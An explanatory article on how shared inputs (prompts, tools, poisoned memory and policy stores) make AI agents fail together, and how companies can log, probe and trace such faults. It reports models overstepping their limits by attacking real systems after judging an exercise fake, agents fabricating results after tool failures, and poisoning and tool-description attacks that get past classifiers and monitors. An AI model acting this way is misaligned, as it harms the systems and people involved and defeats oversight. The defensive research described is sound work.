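These rates are probably higher than an ordinary exercise would produce, because the program running the test tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The models also justified the harm by reasoning, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake.

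In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. In September, the company concluded that it had given those statements too much weight. It now also blamed the models' reasoning, saying that they favoured explanations that let them continue and pursued the task recklessly.

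In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 a single tool result each from its incident. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its steps. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility more often but carried on about as before. It gave up its original route only when a tool result explicitly described the host as on the public internet. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it.

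Anthropic believes a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. But the models also contributed to them, so a company can't rely on its agents to notice, or to stop, when a prompt misdescribes their tools.

### Descriptions that mislead

Agents read every tool description on a server when they connect, so a malicious instruction in a description can affect them even if they never call that tool, much as ContextCrush put commands into documentation. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, explains that such an instruction can also change how an agent uses tools from other, trusted servers. The operator of a remote server can add the instruction after a company has approved the original description, and agents will read the new text without a new approval request.

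*MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, gives examples of such attacks and suggests having a language model check tool descriptions for hidden instructions. This check wouldn't catch an honest mistake about units. If the conversion tool had always returned cents but its description gave the unit as euros, every agent would make the same hundredfold error, even though the tool's code was correct.

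### Defaults that hide errors

If the exchange-rate service goes down, a badly designed conversion tool might fall back on a rate of 1. An invoice for 12,000 dollars would then convert to 12,000 euros instead of 10,000, which is close enough to look right. All three reviewers would get the same wrong figure, whereas they would probably disagree if the tool returned nothing and each invented a figure.

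A default can also disable a security check. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14538* (2026) describes a third flaw in Google's toolbox. The toolbox relied on a trial run of a query to check that it used only permitted datasets. If the trial returned an empty list, the toolbox skipped the check and let the query through.

Agents handle a clear failure better than a partial one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained. Agents fabricated results in up to 38% of runs when the tool returned partial data, whereas they usually reported the failure when the tool refused outright. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), most fabrications occur when the agent's context contains no statement that the tool has failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report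 failure reduced fabrications about tenfold.

The conversion tool should return an error when it has no current rate, and the company's software should then hold the invoice rather than let the agents decide. A successful result should include the currency, the unit, the rate and the rate's date, so the software can reject an amount in cents or a rate from last week.

Refusals delay work, but they make a fault obvious. In November 2025, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted Asana's MCP server for three hours, and Asana reports that about 100 users got errors or couldn't connect. The bug that exposed customers' data produced no such errors and lasted 34 days. If the invoice company works ten hours a day and the conversion tool refuses requests for three of them, about 30 of the company's 100 daily foreign invoices would be delayed.

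### Permissions for each agent

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. Agents 1 to 14 review domestic invoices, so they don't need the conversion tool. None of the reviewers needs permission to release payments, because ordinary software can count the approvals and pay. Each agent should have its own account, since a shared account needs the combined permissions of every agent that uses it.

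The settings show only what the company intended, so someone has to test them. With 20 agents and 8 tools, there are 160 combinations to check. After each update, a program can log in as each agent, try every tool and compare the results with the list of permitted combinations. The most important calls to test are those that should fail, because nobody makes them in normal work. The program also has to try every protocol version a server accepts, because testing only the newest one would have missed the flaw in Google's toolbox.

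### Fixed versions and descriptions

An impostor published a package called postmark-mcp under the name of the mail service Postmark. The package let agents send emails through Postmark and was harmless for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a backdoor that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. The security firm Koi found that the change was a single line. The emails still reached their recipients, so agents received an ordinary success message each time.

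Koi, which sells protection against such packages, reports about 1,500 downloads a week. It guesses that some 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that 20% of downloads were in active use. The author deleted the package from the public registry after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor until it chose to update. Releasing the update to one agent first might not have exposed the backdoor, because that agent's work would have looked normal. To find it, someone had to read the changed line or check the mail logs for unexpected recipients. The hash check for pages and prompts can also cover each tool's code, description and settings.

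With a remote server, the company can record a tool's description but not its code, so the server's operator can change what the tool does without changing the hash. The redirection flaw in Google's toolbox affected every version from 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and a company that had pinned one of these versions kept the flaw until someone noticed the fix and approved the update. For tools that handle payments or email, running a reviewed copy on the company's own machines is safer.

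### Tests with known answers

A tool can start returning wrong results when its code and description haven't changed, because an outside service has. The company can detect this by regularly sending the tool requests whose answers it knows. The choice of requests matters, as these tests of the conversion tool with fixed exchange rates show:

| Request | Correct result in euros | Tool multiplies instead of dividing | Tool returns cents | Tool falls back on a rate of 1 |
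|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 dollars at 1.20 | 10,000 | 14,400 | 1,000,000 | 12,000 |
| 12,000 Swiss francs at 1.00 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |
| 16,000 yen at 160 | 100 | 2,560,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| An unknown currency | Error | Error | Error | The original amount |

The test with Swiss francs misses two of the three faults, because multiplying or dividing by 1 gives the same result. The correct answers must come from outside the tool. For live rates, the company could use a central bank's published rate and allow a difference of, say, 2%.

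If the company ran a test every hour of a ten-hour day, a wrong rate would affect about ten invoices before the company found out, instead of 500 over five days. If it also held each payment until the next test passed, it could stop those ten payments too.

This assumes that the tool is wrong every time. If it fails in a fraction f of calls, the chance that at least one of n tests exposes the fault is

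$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a tool fails in 5% of calls, ten tests on the first day have only a 40% chance of catching the fault. After five days and 50 tests, the chance is 92%, but by then about 25 invoices will have wrong amounts.

Tests also have to cover what a tool does besides returning an answer. For an email tool, the company can send a test message and check the mail log for extra recipients. Test requests should look like ordinary work, because a malicious tool could work normally whenever it detected a test. A safety filter that screens every agent's inputs is a shared tool too, so it needs regular tests with known attacks and known harmless text.

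### Testing what the prompt says about the environment

A base prompt may include a statement that agents can't release payments, or that they are working on a test system. If the statement is wrong, it misleads every agent that reads it. The company should list these statements and test each one from inside an agent's environment, using that agent's account. To test the payment statement, a program could try to send one cent to another of the company's bank accounts. Checking only the plans would have missed the fault in Anthropic's exercises, because both companies believed the environment had no internet access.

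Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also recommends having the model try to escape the environment before the test, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim may lead a model to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

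An instruction can lose its effect as the agent works. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came right before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. A limit stated only at the start of a long task therefore needs a technical block to enforce it.

Agents also need a way to stop when a task is impossible. In one set of replays, Anthropic gave its internal research model a command for abandoning the exercise if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalise the model for using it. The model used the command every time within four steps of finding that its target was missing. The invoice company's equivalent is an instruction to hold the invoice and alert a clerk if a tool fails, and a test should confirm that the alert arrives.

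## Why agreement, safety filters and logs miss a shared cause

Suppose a false page on bank details gets past every check on the invoice company's policy store. Three agents still review each invoice, a filter screens what they read and write, and the software logs their actions. If only one agent had made a mistake, the other two would probably have disagreed. But all three have read the same page, so they agree. The filter finds nothing hostile, and the log shows three ordinary approvals.

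### Five endorsements or one

Agreement is evidence because agents support true claims more often than false ones. Suppose an agent endorses a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. One endorsement then favours the claim by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If five agents judge independently, the ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^5 = 9^5 = 59{,}049$$

If all five agents repeat one source that is only as reliable as a single agent, the last four endorsements add nothing, and the evidence stays at 9 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same two extremes, in which independent votes each add evidence and any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one.

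The difference matters most for surprising claims. Suppose the company would have put the odds at 99 to 1 against a policy that lets suppliers change their bank details by email. A five-to-nil vote would make the odds about 596 to 1 in favour if the five endorsements were independent, but still 11 to 1 against if all five repeated one page.

Agents can also give different reasons and still depend on the same evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed that led them towards a false rumour. They accepted the rumour more than half the time, both under a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers. According to the paper, different explanations may all rest on one unverified connection.

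### When unanimity should lower confidence

Most groups of agents are neither fully independent nor mere copies of one source. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every agent endorse the claim, true or not, and that otherwise they judge independently at the rates above. Let c be the chance of the shared fault and n the number of agents. If all n endorse the claim, the evidence favours it by

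$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,0.9^n}{c + (1-c)\,0.1^n}$$

| Agents, all endorsing the claim | Evidence if they are independent | Evidence with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion to 1 | 13 to 1 |

When agents may share a fault, their unanimous agreement is strongest as evidence with three agents, and agreement among ten is weaker evidence than agreement among two. Ten independent agents would all endorse a true claim only about 35% of the time, and twenty only 12%, so the larger the unanimous group, the more likely it is that a shared fault produced the agreement.

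*Too good to be true* (2016) finds the same effect among witnesses at police line-ups. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. The paper also calculates that an ancient court procedure of throwing out unanimous convictions makes a false conviction much less likely.

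Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies a similar argument to AI agents: when they have the same weaknesses, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". Two of its three authors also worked on Reid and colleagues' risk report. An operator sees several agents check the work and agree with high confidence, just as they would in a working system. Gradient Institute therefore advises organisations to treat unanimity in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning. Its main evidence is a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

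Agents also agree when the answer is plain. Twenty reviewers asked whether an invoice for 50 euros exceeds a limit of 5,000 should all say no. In the formula, if independent agents endorse a plainly true claim 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, twenty endorsements still favour it by 98 to 1. Unanimity then no longer counts against the claim, although the shared fault caps the evidence at 1/c, or 100 to 1.

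Agreement between different models can also be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took twelve answers from Qwen3-235B to each problem in a 2024 mathematics competition and had a group of different models choose among them. The group chose a correct answer for 56.7% of the problems, the highest score possible with those answers. Taking Qwen's most frequent answer scored 36.7%, and having a single model check the answers scored 30%. However, the problems did not depend on a policy store, so this test is weak evidence about agents that all read the same false page.

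A company that investigated every unanimous vote would waste much of its clerks' time on clear cases. It would do better to investigate unanimous votes where it expected disagreement, such as on a new supplier's first invoice or a type of case that reviewers have often disagreed about.

### Why no agent stands out

Many organisations monitor agents by comparing them with each other. Suppose each of the company's twenty agents normally holds about 10% of its invoices, and software alerts a clerk when an agent's rate is more than three percentage points from the average. An employee then limits the purchase-order rule to invoices above 5,000 euros, and every agent's rate falls to 6%. So does the average, so the software sends no alert. If only one agent had received the edit, the average would have been 9.8%, and the software would have flagged that agent for being 3.8 points below it.

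In general, if x_i is one agent's rate, x̄ is the average and a shared fault shifts every rate by d, then

$$(x_i + d) - (\bar{x} + d) = x_i - \bar{x}$$

The shift cancels, as the factor k did when the reviewers compared two amounts from the same faulty conversion tool. This kind of monitoring therefore works best against a fault in one agent and fails completely against a fault that affects all of them equally. A faulty rule can even make the agents look more reliable, because they disagree less often if it replaces a question of judgement with a simple instruction.

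Rules that call for help only when agents disagree have the same weakness. A system for medical questions in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked up further evidence only when the first vote was split, so a mistake that every model had learned in training would go unchecked. The invoice company would have the same problem if it sent only split votes to a clerk.

### Supervisors who read the same page, or only a summary

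The company could add another agent to supervise the reviewers. If the supervisor searches the same policy store, it will probably find the same false page and confirm the mistake. If it reads only the reviewers' reports, it may have no way to find the mistake.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tests the second situation in Claude Code and Codex. Both products let a strong lead agent hand work to cheaper subagents. The lead agents were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the subagents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each agent had to answer 180 questions about fictional events from a folder of files. The researchers left the true record in the folder and added forged ones. Most forgeries had two warning signs: they were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

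This table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180:

| Product and forgery | Lead agent reads the files | Cheaper subagent reads and reports | Equally strong subagent reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, one forged annotation | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged annotation | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, forged correction without warning signs | 175 | 173 | Not tested |
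| Codex, forged correction without warning signs | 180 | 180 | Not tested |

Delegating to equally strong subagents produced almost no errors, and delegating with an unpoisoned folder produced none, so delegation alone did not cause the errors.

In the test with five forged documents, Claude Opus 5 pointed out the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. When a cheaper subagent read them, its report mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 runs. The lead agent then answered wrongly in 21 of the 96 runs where the report mentioned it (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't (64%). The omission plausibly caused many of these errors, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control what the subagent left out. In the test with the single annotation, reports that omitted the warning sign did not lead to clearly more errors than those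 that kept it.

A second experiment used a chain of three agents in a simulated setting. An attacker misled a worker, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' reports into an answer. The researchers tried five models as the aggregator, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. When the worker had accepted the false claim, the aggregators repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original source, they could judge the evidence themselves and made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still misled.

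Reading the source helps only if something in it reveals the fault. When forged corrections had no warning signs, both lead agents accepted nearly all the ones they read themselves. A supervisor with full access to the policy store may therefore approve a payment based on a well-written false page.

A subagent's output can also become a shared input. If all three invoice reviewers get their policy summary from one search agent, an error in that summary reaches all of them, even if they run on different models. The reach table therefore needs a row for the search agent's reports.

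A panel of supervisors would have the same weakness as the nine AI judges whose votes were worth only about two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the judgments of more accurate frontier models are even less independent. Some developers keep only the training examples that several judges approve. In the paper's experiment, this selection let the judges' shared errors into the training data.

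### What the filters in one experiment detected

A false policy page may contain nothing that a filter against hostile content would flag. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on false policies in a store that several agents shared.

The agents prepared reports for executives. The first looked up the relevant policies, the second summarised what they required and the third wrote the report. All three searched the same store of 90 genuine background documents, and each search returned three. After each session, the software saved the agents' outputs in that store. Privacy rules prohibited certain details in the reports, such as customer numbers and patient identifiers.

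The researchers prepared 70 false entries, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, each meant to make the agents include a prohibited detail. They ran the agents once with each entry in the store and once without it, so they could subtract the violations that would have happened anyway. They repeated this using five open models, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 7B. Another model, Phi-4, judged whether the outputs broke the rules.

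With gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the 70 entries increased violations. In the other five cases, the model included the prohibited detail even without the entry. Twenty-two of the 65 entries misled all three agents, 26 misled two and 17 misled one. On average, the share of outputs that broke the rules rose by 69 percentage points. The rise was smallest for Mistral, at 51 points.

For 59 of the 65 entries, gpt-oss-20b cited the false document as its authority in its reasoning before complying. The classifiers examined only the finished text, which did not include that reasoning. A company that keeps its agents' reasoning would have a valuable clue, although the reasoning for the other six entries didn't mention the document.

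The four classifiers checked each entry when it entered the store, again when each agent retrieved it, and once more in the final report. This table gives the share of checks in which each classifier raised an alarm:

| Classifier | Entry into the store | Retrieval by an agent | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
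| WildGuard | 14% | 0% to 4.5% | 30% |

The paper's abstract reports zero detections for all four classifiers, but its detailed results show this only for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. Ahad and colleagues treat these two as the specialists, and AprielGuard's developers trained it on memory poisoning in particular. The two general classifiers did better, mostly by flagging the final report. Such flags would stop some bad reports but would not show that a document in the store had caused them.

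Although the two specialised classifiers flagged none of these entries, they flagged all ten examples of two older attacks on agents' memory. Ahad and colleagues set out to write entries that would pass the filters, so their results show that such entries can exist but don't measure how often filters miss poisoning in general. The researchers also rewrote five of the entries from policies into bare commands. WildGuard flagged four of these, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged only one each, so the policy format can't fully explain why the specialised classifiers missed the originals.

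Searching the outputs for the names of prohibited fields would also have missed most violations. A text search found such a name in 19% of outputs, while Phi-4 found prohibited information in 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the information without using the exact field name. The high compliance figures therefore depend on Phi-4's classifications, and the true rate is lower if Phi-4 flagged outputs that contained no prohibited information.

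The researchers also followed 14 of the most effective entries over 20 sessions with four of the models. The share of outputs that obeyed the rules fell to 19% of its initial level within five sessions and stayed there. In 36 of the 56 entry-model pairs, every output broke the rules by the fifth session.

The five models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and nearly all the tests used one framework, LangGraph, with one kind of store. In a small trial with AutoGen, four of five entries still worked. A stronger model might question more of the entries, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always accepted forged corrections that had no warning signs. A stronger model alone is therefore unlikely to protect a company from a false policy that looks genuine. A store with thousands of policy pages may be harder to poison than one with 90 documents, because a false page has to outrank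 more genuine ones.

Even a filter that interprets policy correctly can fail if it checks documents one at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) shows that checks made when records are written can admit records that become harmful only when an agent retrieves them together or a particular event triggers them. In the invoice company, one page might place old suppliers under a "simplified procedure", and another might waive the phone call for that procedure. A clerk who reads only one of the pages may see nothing wrong.

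### Why the investigation blamed the model

When agents repeatedly break a rule, people are likely to suspect the model. Ahad and colleagues imagine a company that finds customer numbers in its board reports and retrains the model. The violations return at the next reporting date because the false document is still in the store. A company that rents its model would probably switch to another one, but that might not help either, since all five models in the experiment followed the false entries.

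To see whether an investigation would find the real cause, the researchers applied three published methods to 64 cases that they knew the false entries had caused. The methods analyse the records of a failed task to find which agent made the decisive mistake and when:

| Method | Blamed the store | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations in the log | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Reasoning from the log about what would have prevented the failure | 0 | 64 | 0 |
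| Step-by-step analysis of the agents' reasoning | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The first method was no better than a coin toss, the second was always wrong and the third never reached a conclusion. Their developers built them to find a faulty agent, not a faulty document, so these failures count less against them. The failures are still a warning to companies that would use similar tools after an incident.

This cycle of retraining and relapse is a plausible prediction, but the evidence Ahad and colleagues cite does not show that it has begun. They say 31 organisations are already in it, based on Microsoft's report on 31 companies. Those companies had planted the promotional prompts and were not victims trying to repair a model.

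The paper also presents a theorem, which holds that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned store from a misaligned model, meaning one whose own training makes it break the rules. Let v(M, S) be the rate at which a model M breaks the rules when it uses a store S. Take a normal model M, a clean store S and a false document d. The proof imagines a misaligned model M′ that breaks the rules as often with the clean store as M does with the poisoned one:

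$$v(M, S + d) = v(M', S)$$

The paper then replaces d in the second store with a harmless document chosen to rank equally high in searches. The classifiers pass both documents, and the agents produce the same prohibited outputs. The paper concludes that the two systems leave identical logs.

This is true only if the auditor doesn't look at the retrieved text. The proof defines the log as including the passages each agent retrieved, so one log contains a false policy demanding customer numbers and the other contains a harmless document. An auditor can tell the logs apart by comparing the passages with the official policy. A quick reading might not be enough, because the researchers kept only machine-written entries that three people, unaware of the study's purpose, had rated as plausible policy.

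An auditor who can't recognise the false document can still change the store. Without d,

$$v(M, S) < v(M', S)$$

because the normal model stops breaking the rules and the misaligned one continues. Testing the model with an empty store would reveal the same difference, although Ahad and colleagues list such testing, known as red-teaming, among the methods that can't work. Their theorem therefore applies only to an auditor who neither inspects the store nor varies it. Their own tracing method removes documents and runs the agents again.

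### How content loses its origin

An auditor can inspect the retrieved text only if there is a record of it. Some agents fetch memories by calling a tool, which leaves an entry in the tool log. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines attacks that leave such a trace. When the framework itself retrieves passages and adds them to the context before the model runs, the tool log has no entry for the retrieval. At the invoice company, the log would then show the approval and the call to the conversion tool but not the false page on bank details, so the company has to log these retrievals separately.

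Even a complete record of the text may not show who wrote it. Ahad and colleagues note that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't label stored documents with their source by default, so an agent receives a supplier's upload and the finance director's policy in the same form.

Labels can also disappear between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, an existing defence that uses labels to track which content is untrusted during a session. In the first session, FIDES blocked 99 of the 101 attacks that could have done harm. But it did not save its labels in the shared store, so agents in the next session retrieved the same content without them, and all 101 attacks succeeded. A company that tested only single sessions would have missed this failure.

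Summaries can also obscure where a claim came from. If an agent summarises a supplier's page and saves the result, the software may record the agent as the author, making an outsider's claim look like the company's own. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that their provenance labels don't solve this. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which planted instructions altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's summary of one session and so reached later sessions.

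Several summaries of one page can then look like several sources. Suppose each invoice reviewer saves a note that a supplier may change its bank details by email. A fourth agent finds notes by three authors and counts three confirmations, but all three notes came from the same false page. By the earlier calculation, the fourth agent would treat the evidence as 729 to 1 when it is 9 to 1.

Yang and colleagues observe that a multi-agent process can become unsafe even when each exchange between agents is valid, because a summary, a saved record or a delegated task has dropped information that a later decision needs. In such cases, monitoring a single agent shows only valid exchanges.

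### Harm that comes later

The notes in an agent's memory may also have no effect for a long time. In an article republished by Stuff, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that covered 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The four kinds of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors activated by a trigger, and slow drift.

The researchers followed each agent over a series of interactions instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the series. Slow drift and triggered backdoors could pass checks that examined one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour became more suspicious, then less, before the harm occurred, so a clerk who saw it improve might wrongly close the investigation. Because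 the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't show how common they are in real deployments.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned memory, describes the delay with two equations:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session, including tool results. U is the software's process for updating the memory. At the start of a session, the search ρ uses the new request x_t to select the memories c_t the agent will read. If a false tool result appears in session 3, U can carry it into M_3, and any later request that matches it can retrieve it. The attacker doesn't have to change any later request or tool result. U may also extract parts of a record or merge it with others, so a company that searches the memory for the original sentence may not find it.

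Whether the harm appears depends on the task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that, when agents had to carry out actions, requests related to the attacker's goal retrieved the poisoned memory 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 13% to 18% for unrelated requests. Retrieval alone did not cause harm, but agents often used the memory. On related tasks, Claude used it in 60% of cases, the lowest rate among the models tested, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 used it in 79% to 83%. Attacks succeeded at every stage, from planting the memory to the harmful action, in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, but in at most 5% of unrelated ones. An agent could also act on the poisoned memory while appearing to do what the user had asked.

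At the invoice company, an attacker might upload the false page on bank details in March and send the forged email in June. A clerk who tests the agents on ordinary invoices in March will see correct decisions, because the agents don't search for changed bank details when they process those invoices. If the company deletes its upload records after 60 days, it can't look up in June who added the page. Anthropic was able to find one of its own incidents about seven months later only because it still had the transcripts.

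## Detecting a shared cause and tracing it to its source

If the invoice company discovers in June that it has paid a thief, it has to trace the payment back to what the three reviewers read. Ideally, it would find the false page before anyone loses money. Either way, it needs records that it must already be keeping.

### What to log for every task

For each task, the software should save:

- the model's version and the hash of the standing instructions in each call
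- each search query, with the identifiers and exact text of the passages that entered the context
- each tool call, with the tool's version and settings, the request and the result
- the agent's decision and, where available, its reasoning

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) similarly calls for logging document identifiers, the boundaries of each retrieved passage and the exact text in the prompt. An identifier alone isn't enough, because someone may later edit the document or the software may split it into different passages. The software may also retrieve more passages than it gives to the model, so the log has to show which ones the model received.

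With these records, the company can compare failed tasks with the rest. Suppose clerks find 40 wrong payments among a month's 10,000 invoices:

| Logged input | Share of the 40 wrong payments | Share of the other invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Current base system prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Page on approval limits | 95% | 94% |
| Page on changed bank details | 90% | 0.5% |
| Conversion tool | 20% | 20% |

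The page on changed bank details is 180 times as common among the wrong payments, so the company should test it first. The page may still be correct, because a correct page on the same subject would come up for the same invoices. The comparison also can't show whether the base prompt is at fault, because every task includes it. To check the prompt, the company has to compare error rates before and after each release, which works only if nothing else changed at the same time.

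Yang and colleagues point out that an observer who sees more of a system can reconstruct more of an attack, but also gathers sensitive data in one place. This log would contain every supplier's bank details. Agents should not be able to edit or search the log, or it would become another shared input.

### Probes with known answers

A probe is an invented task with a known answer. The company mixes probes into the ordinary work, and each one passes through the whole process, so it can reveal a fault in the prompt, the store or a tool. The payment software recognises the probes and never pays them, but the agents can't tell them from real invoices.

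Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of tasks, and the probes resemble the normal mix of work. As with the tool tests, n probes catch the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

rounded up. The company needs 59 probes for a fault that affects 5% of tasks, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For rare faults, n is close to 3/f.

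A shared fault is likely to mislead all three reviewers or none, so sending them the same probe doesn't count as three tests. If a company sends 100 probes to all three reviewers, it has a 63% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of probes, not the 95% chance that 300 separate tests would give.

At 30 probes a day, it takes ten days to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% fault and 100 days for a 0.1% fault. The company processes 500 invoices a day, so either fault will have affected about 50 invoices in total by then. Sending twice as many probes a day would halve that number.

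Choosing probes deliberately takes far fewer probes than sending random ones. A false page on bank details might affect only one invoice in 1,000, but a probe in which a supplier changes its bank details would probably retrieve it every time. If the company sent one probe for each rule in its payment policy every day, it would have a good chance of catching this fault on the first day. Random probes are still useful for faults nobody has thought of.

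One wrong answer doesn't prove that a shared input is faulty. If each reviewer misses 5% of bad invoices, it will miss about 15 of the 299 used as probes. If the reviewers' errors were independent, all three would miss the same probe only once in 8,000 cases. In the earlier beta-factor example, the rate was about one in 200, so all three would miss one or two of the 299 probes. The company should rerun such a probe several times, because an accidental coincidence will usually disappear, while a false page will keep producing the same wrong answer.

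### Control copies

A control copy is an agent that gets the same task without the shared input under test. The company compares the control copy's answer with the ordinary agent's, so it can use real invoices without knowing the correct answer.

Removing an input can change the answer for harmless reasons. A reviewer with no payment policy, for example, might hold every invoice. Substituting another version is usually better, such as last month's approved copy of the policy store, the previous base prompt or a second source of exchange rates. Yang and colleagues note that several parts of a multi-agent system often change together, and they recommend varying one at a time where possible. If a control copy has both an old prompt and an old store, either could have caused a difference in its answer.

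Models can also give different answers to the same task on different runs. Suppose a reviewer approves a borderline invoice half the time, whichever store it uses. Three approvals with the live store and three holds with the control store would then occur by chance in one of every 64 (2⁶) comparisons. With five runs per store, the same split would occur in one of every 1,024 (2¹⁰). If the company compared 500 such invoices a day, it would get about eight false alarms a day with three runs per store, but only about one every two days with five.

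To look for a general effect, the company can run many invoices once with each store and count only those on which the answers differ. If the choice of store makes no difference, the agent with the live store should be the one that approves in about half of these disagreements. Suppose 200 invoices produce 12 disagreements. By chance alone, the agent with the live store would be the one that approves in at least 11 of them only 0.3% of the time, whereas a split of seven to five would be little evidence of an effect.

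A sample of 200 invoices will probably miss a false page that affects only one in 1,000, so the company should also run control copies on selected invoices, such as every invoice with new bank details.

Even a real difference can have a harmless cause. If the approval limit changed last week, the control copy is using the old limit, so a clerk has to decide which answer is right. Comparing against last month's store also can't reveal an error that the store already contained. The control copy needs its own memory, or it could read a note from a misled reviewer and repeat the mistake without retrieving the false page.

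### Pages that come up for too many queries

A false page that is meant to influence many kinds of agent may appear in searches on unrelated subjects. Ahad and colleagues measure this with a score they call Wide Retrieval Coverage. Let Q be a set of query types, and let ρ(m, q) be 1 if page m is among the top k results for query q and 0 otherwise. The distance d between two queries is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The score is

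$$\mathrm{WRC}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q|\,(|Q|-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d(q_i, q_j)\,\rho(m, q_i)\,\rho(m, q_j)$$

A page's score is the average distance over all pairs of queries, with a pair counting as 0 unless the page comes up for both. Suppose the invoice company has queries on bank details, approval limits and travel, with distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 between them. A page that comes up for all three queries scores 0.7. A page that comes up only for the two closest queries scores 0.2, which is 0.6 divided by three pairs, and a page that comes up for only one query scores 0.

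All 18 false documents scored 1.485 or 1.544, and all eight genuine ones scored 0. However, the published formula can't produce 1.544. Its maximum for three vectors is 1.5, which occurs when they point 120 degrees away from each other. There must be an error in the formula or the calculation, although a corrected score would probably still separate the two groups.

Ahad and colleagues also rewrote false documents in 25 ways to narrow the range of queries that retrieved them. In 11 cases the score fell below the alarm threshold, but the document also stopped causing violations.

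These results may not carry over to other systems. The three agents in the experiment had different jobs and sent different queries, so a document had to come up for all three queries to mislead all three agents. The invoice reviewers all do the same job, so a false page on bank details can mislead all three through a single type of query, but it would score 0.

The threshold was also high. In the full set of 70 false entries, several came up for only two of the three queries but still caused violations. Such an entry can score at most 0.67 under the published formula, well below the threshold of 1.4848. Ahad and colleagues concede that their argument covers only single entries. An attacker could keep every score low by using several narrow documents, one for each agent.

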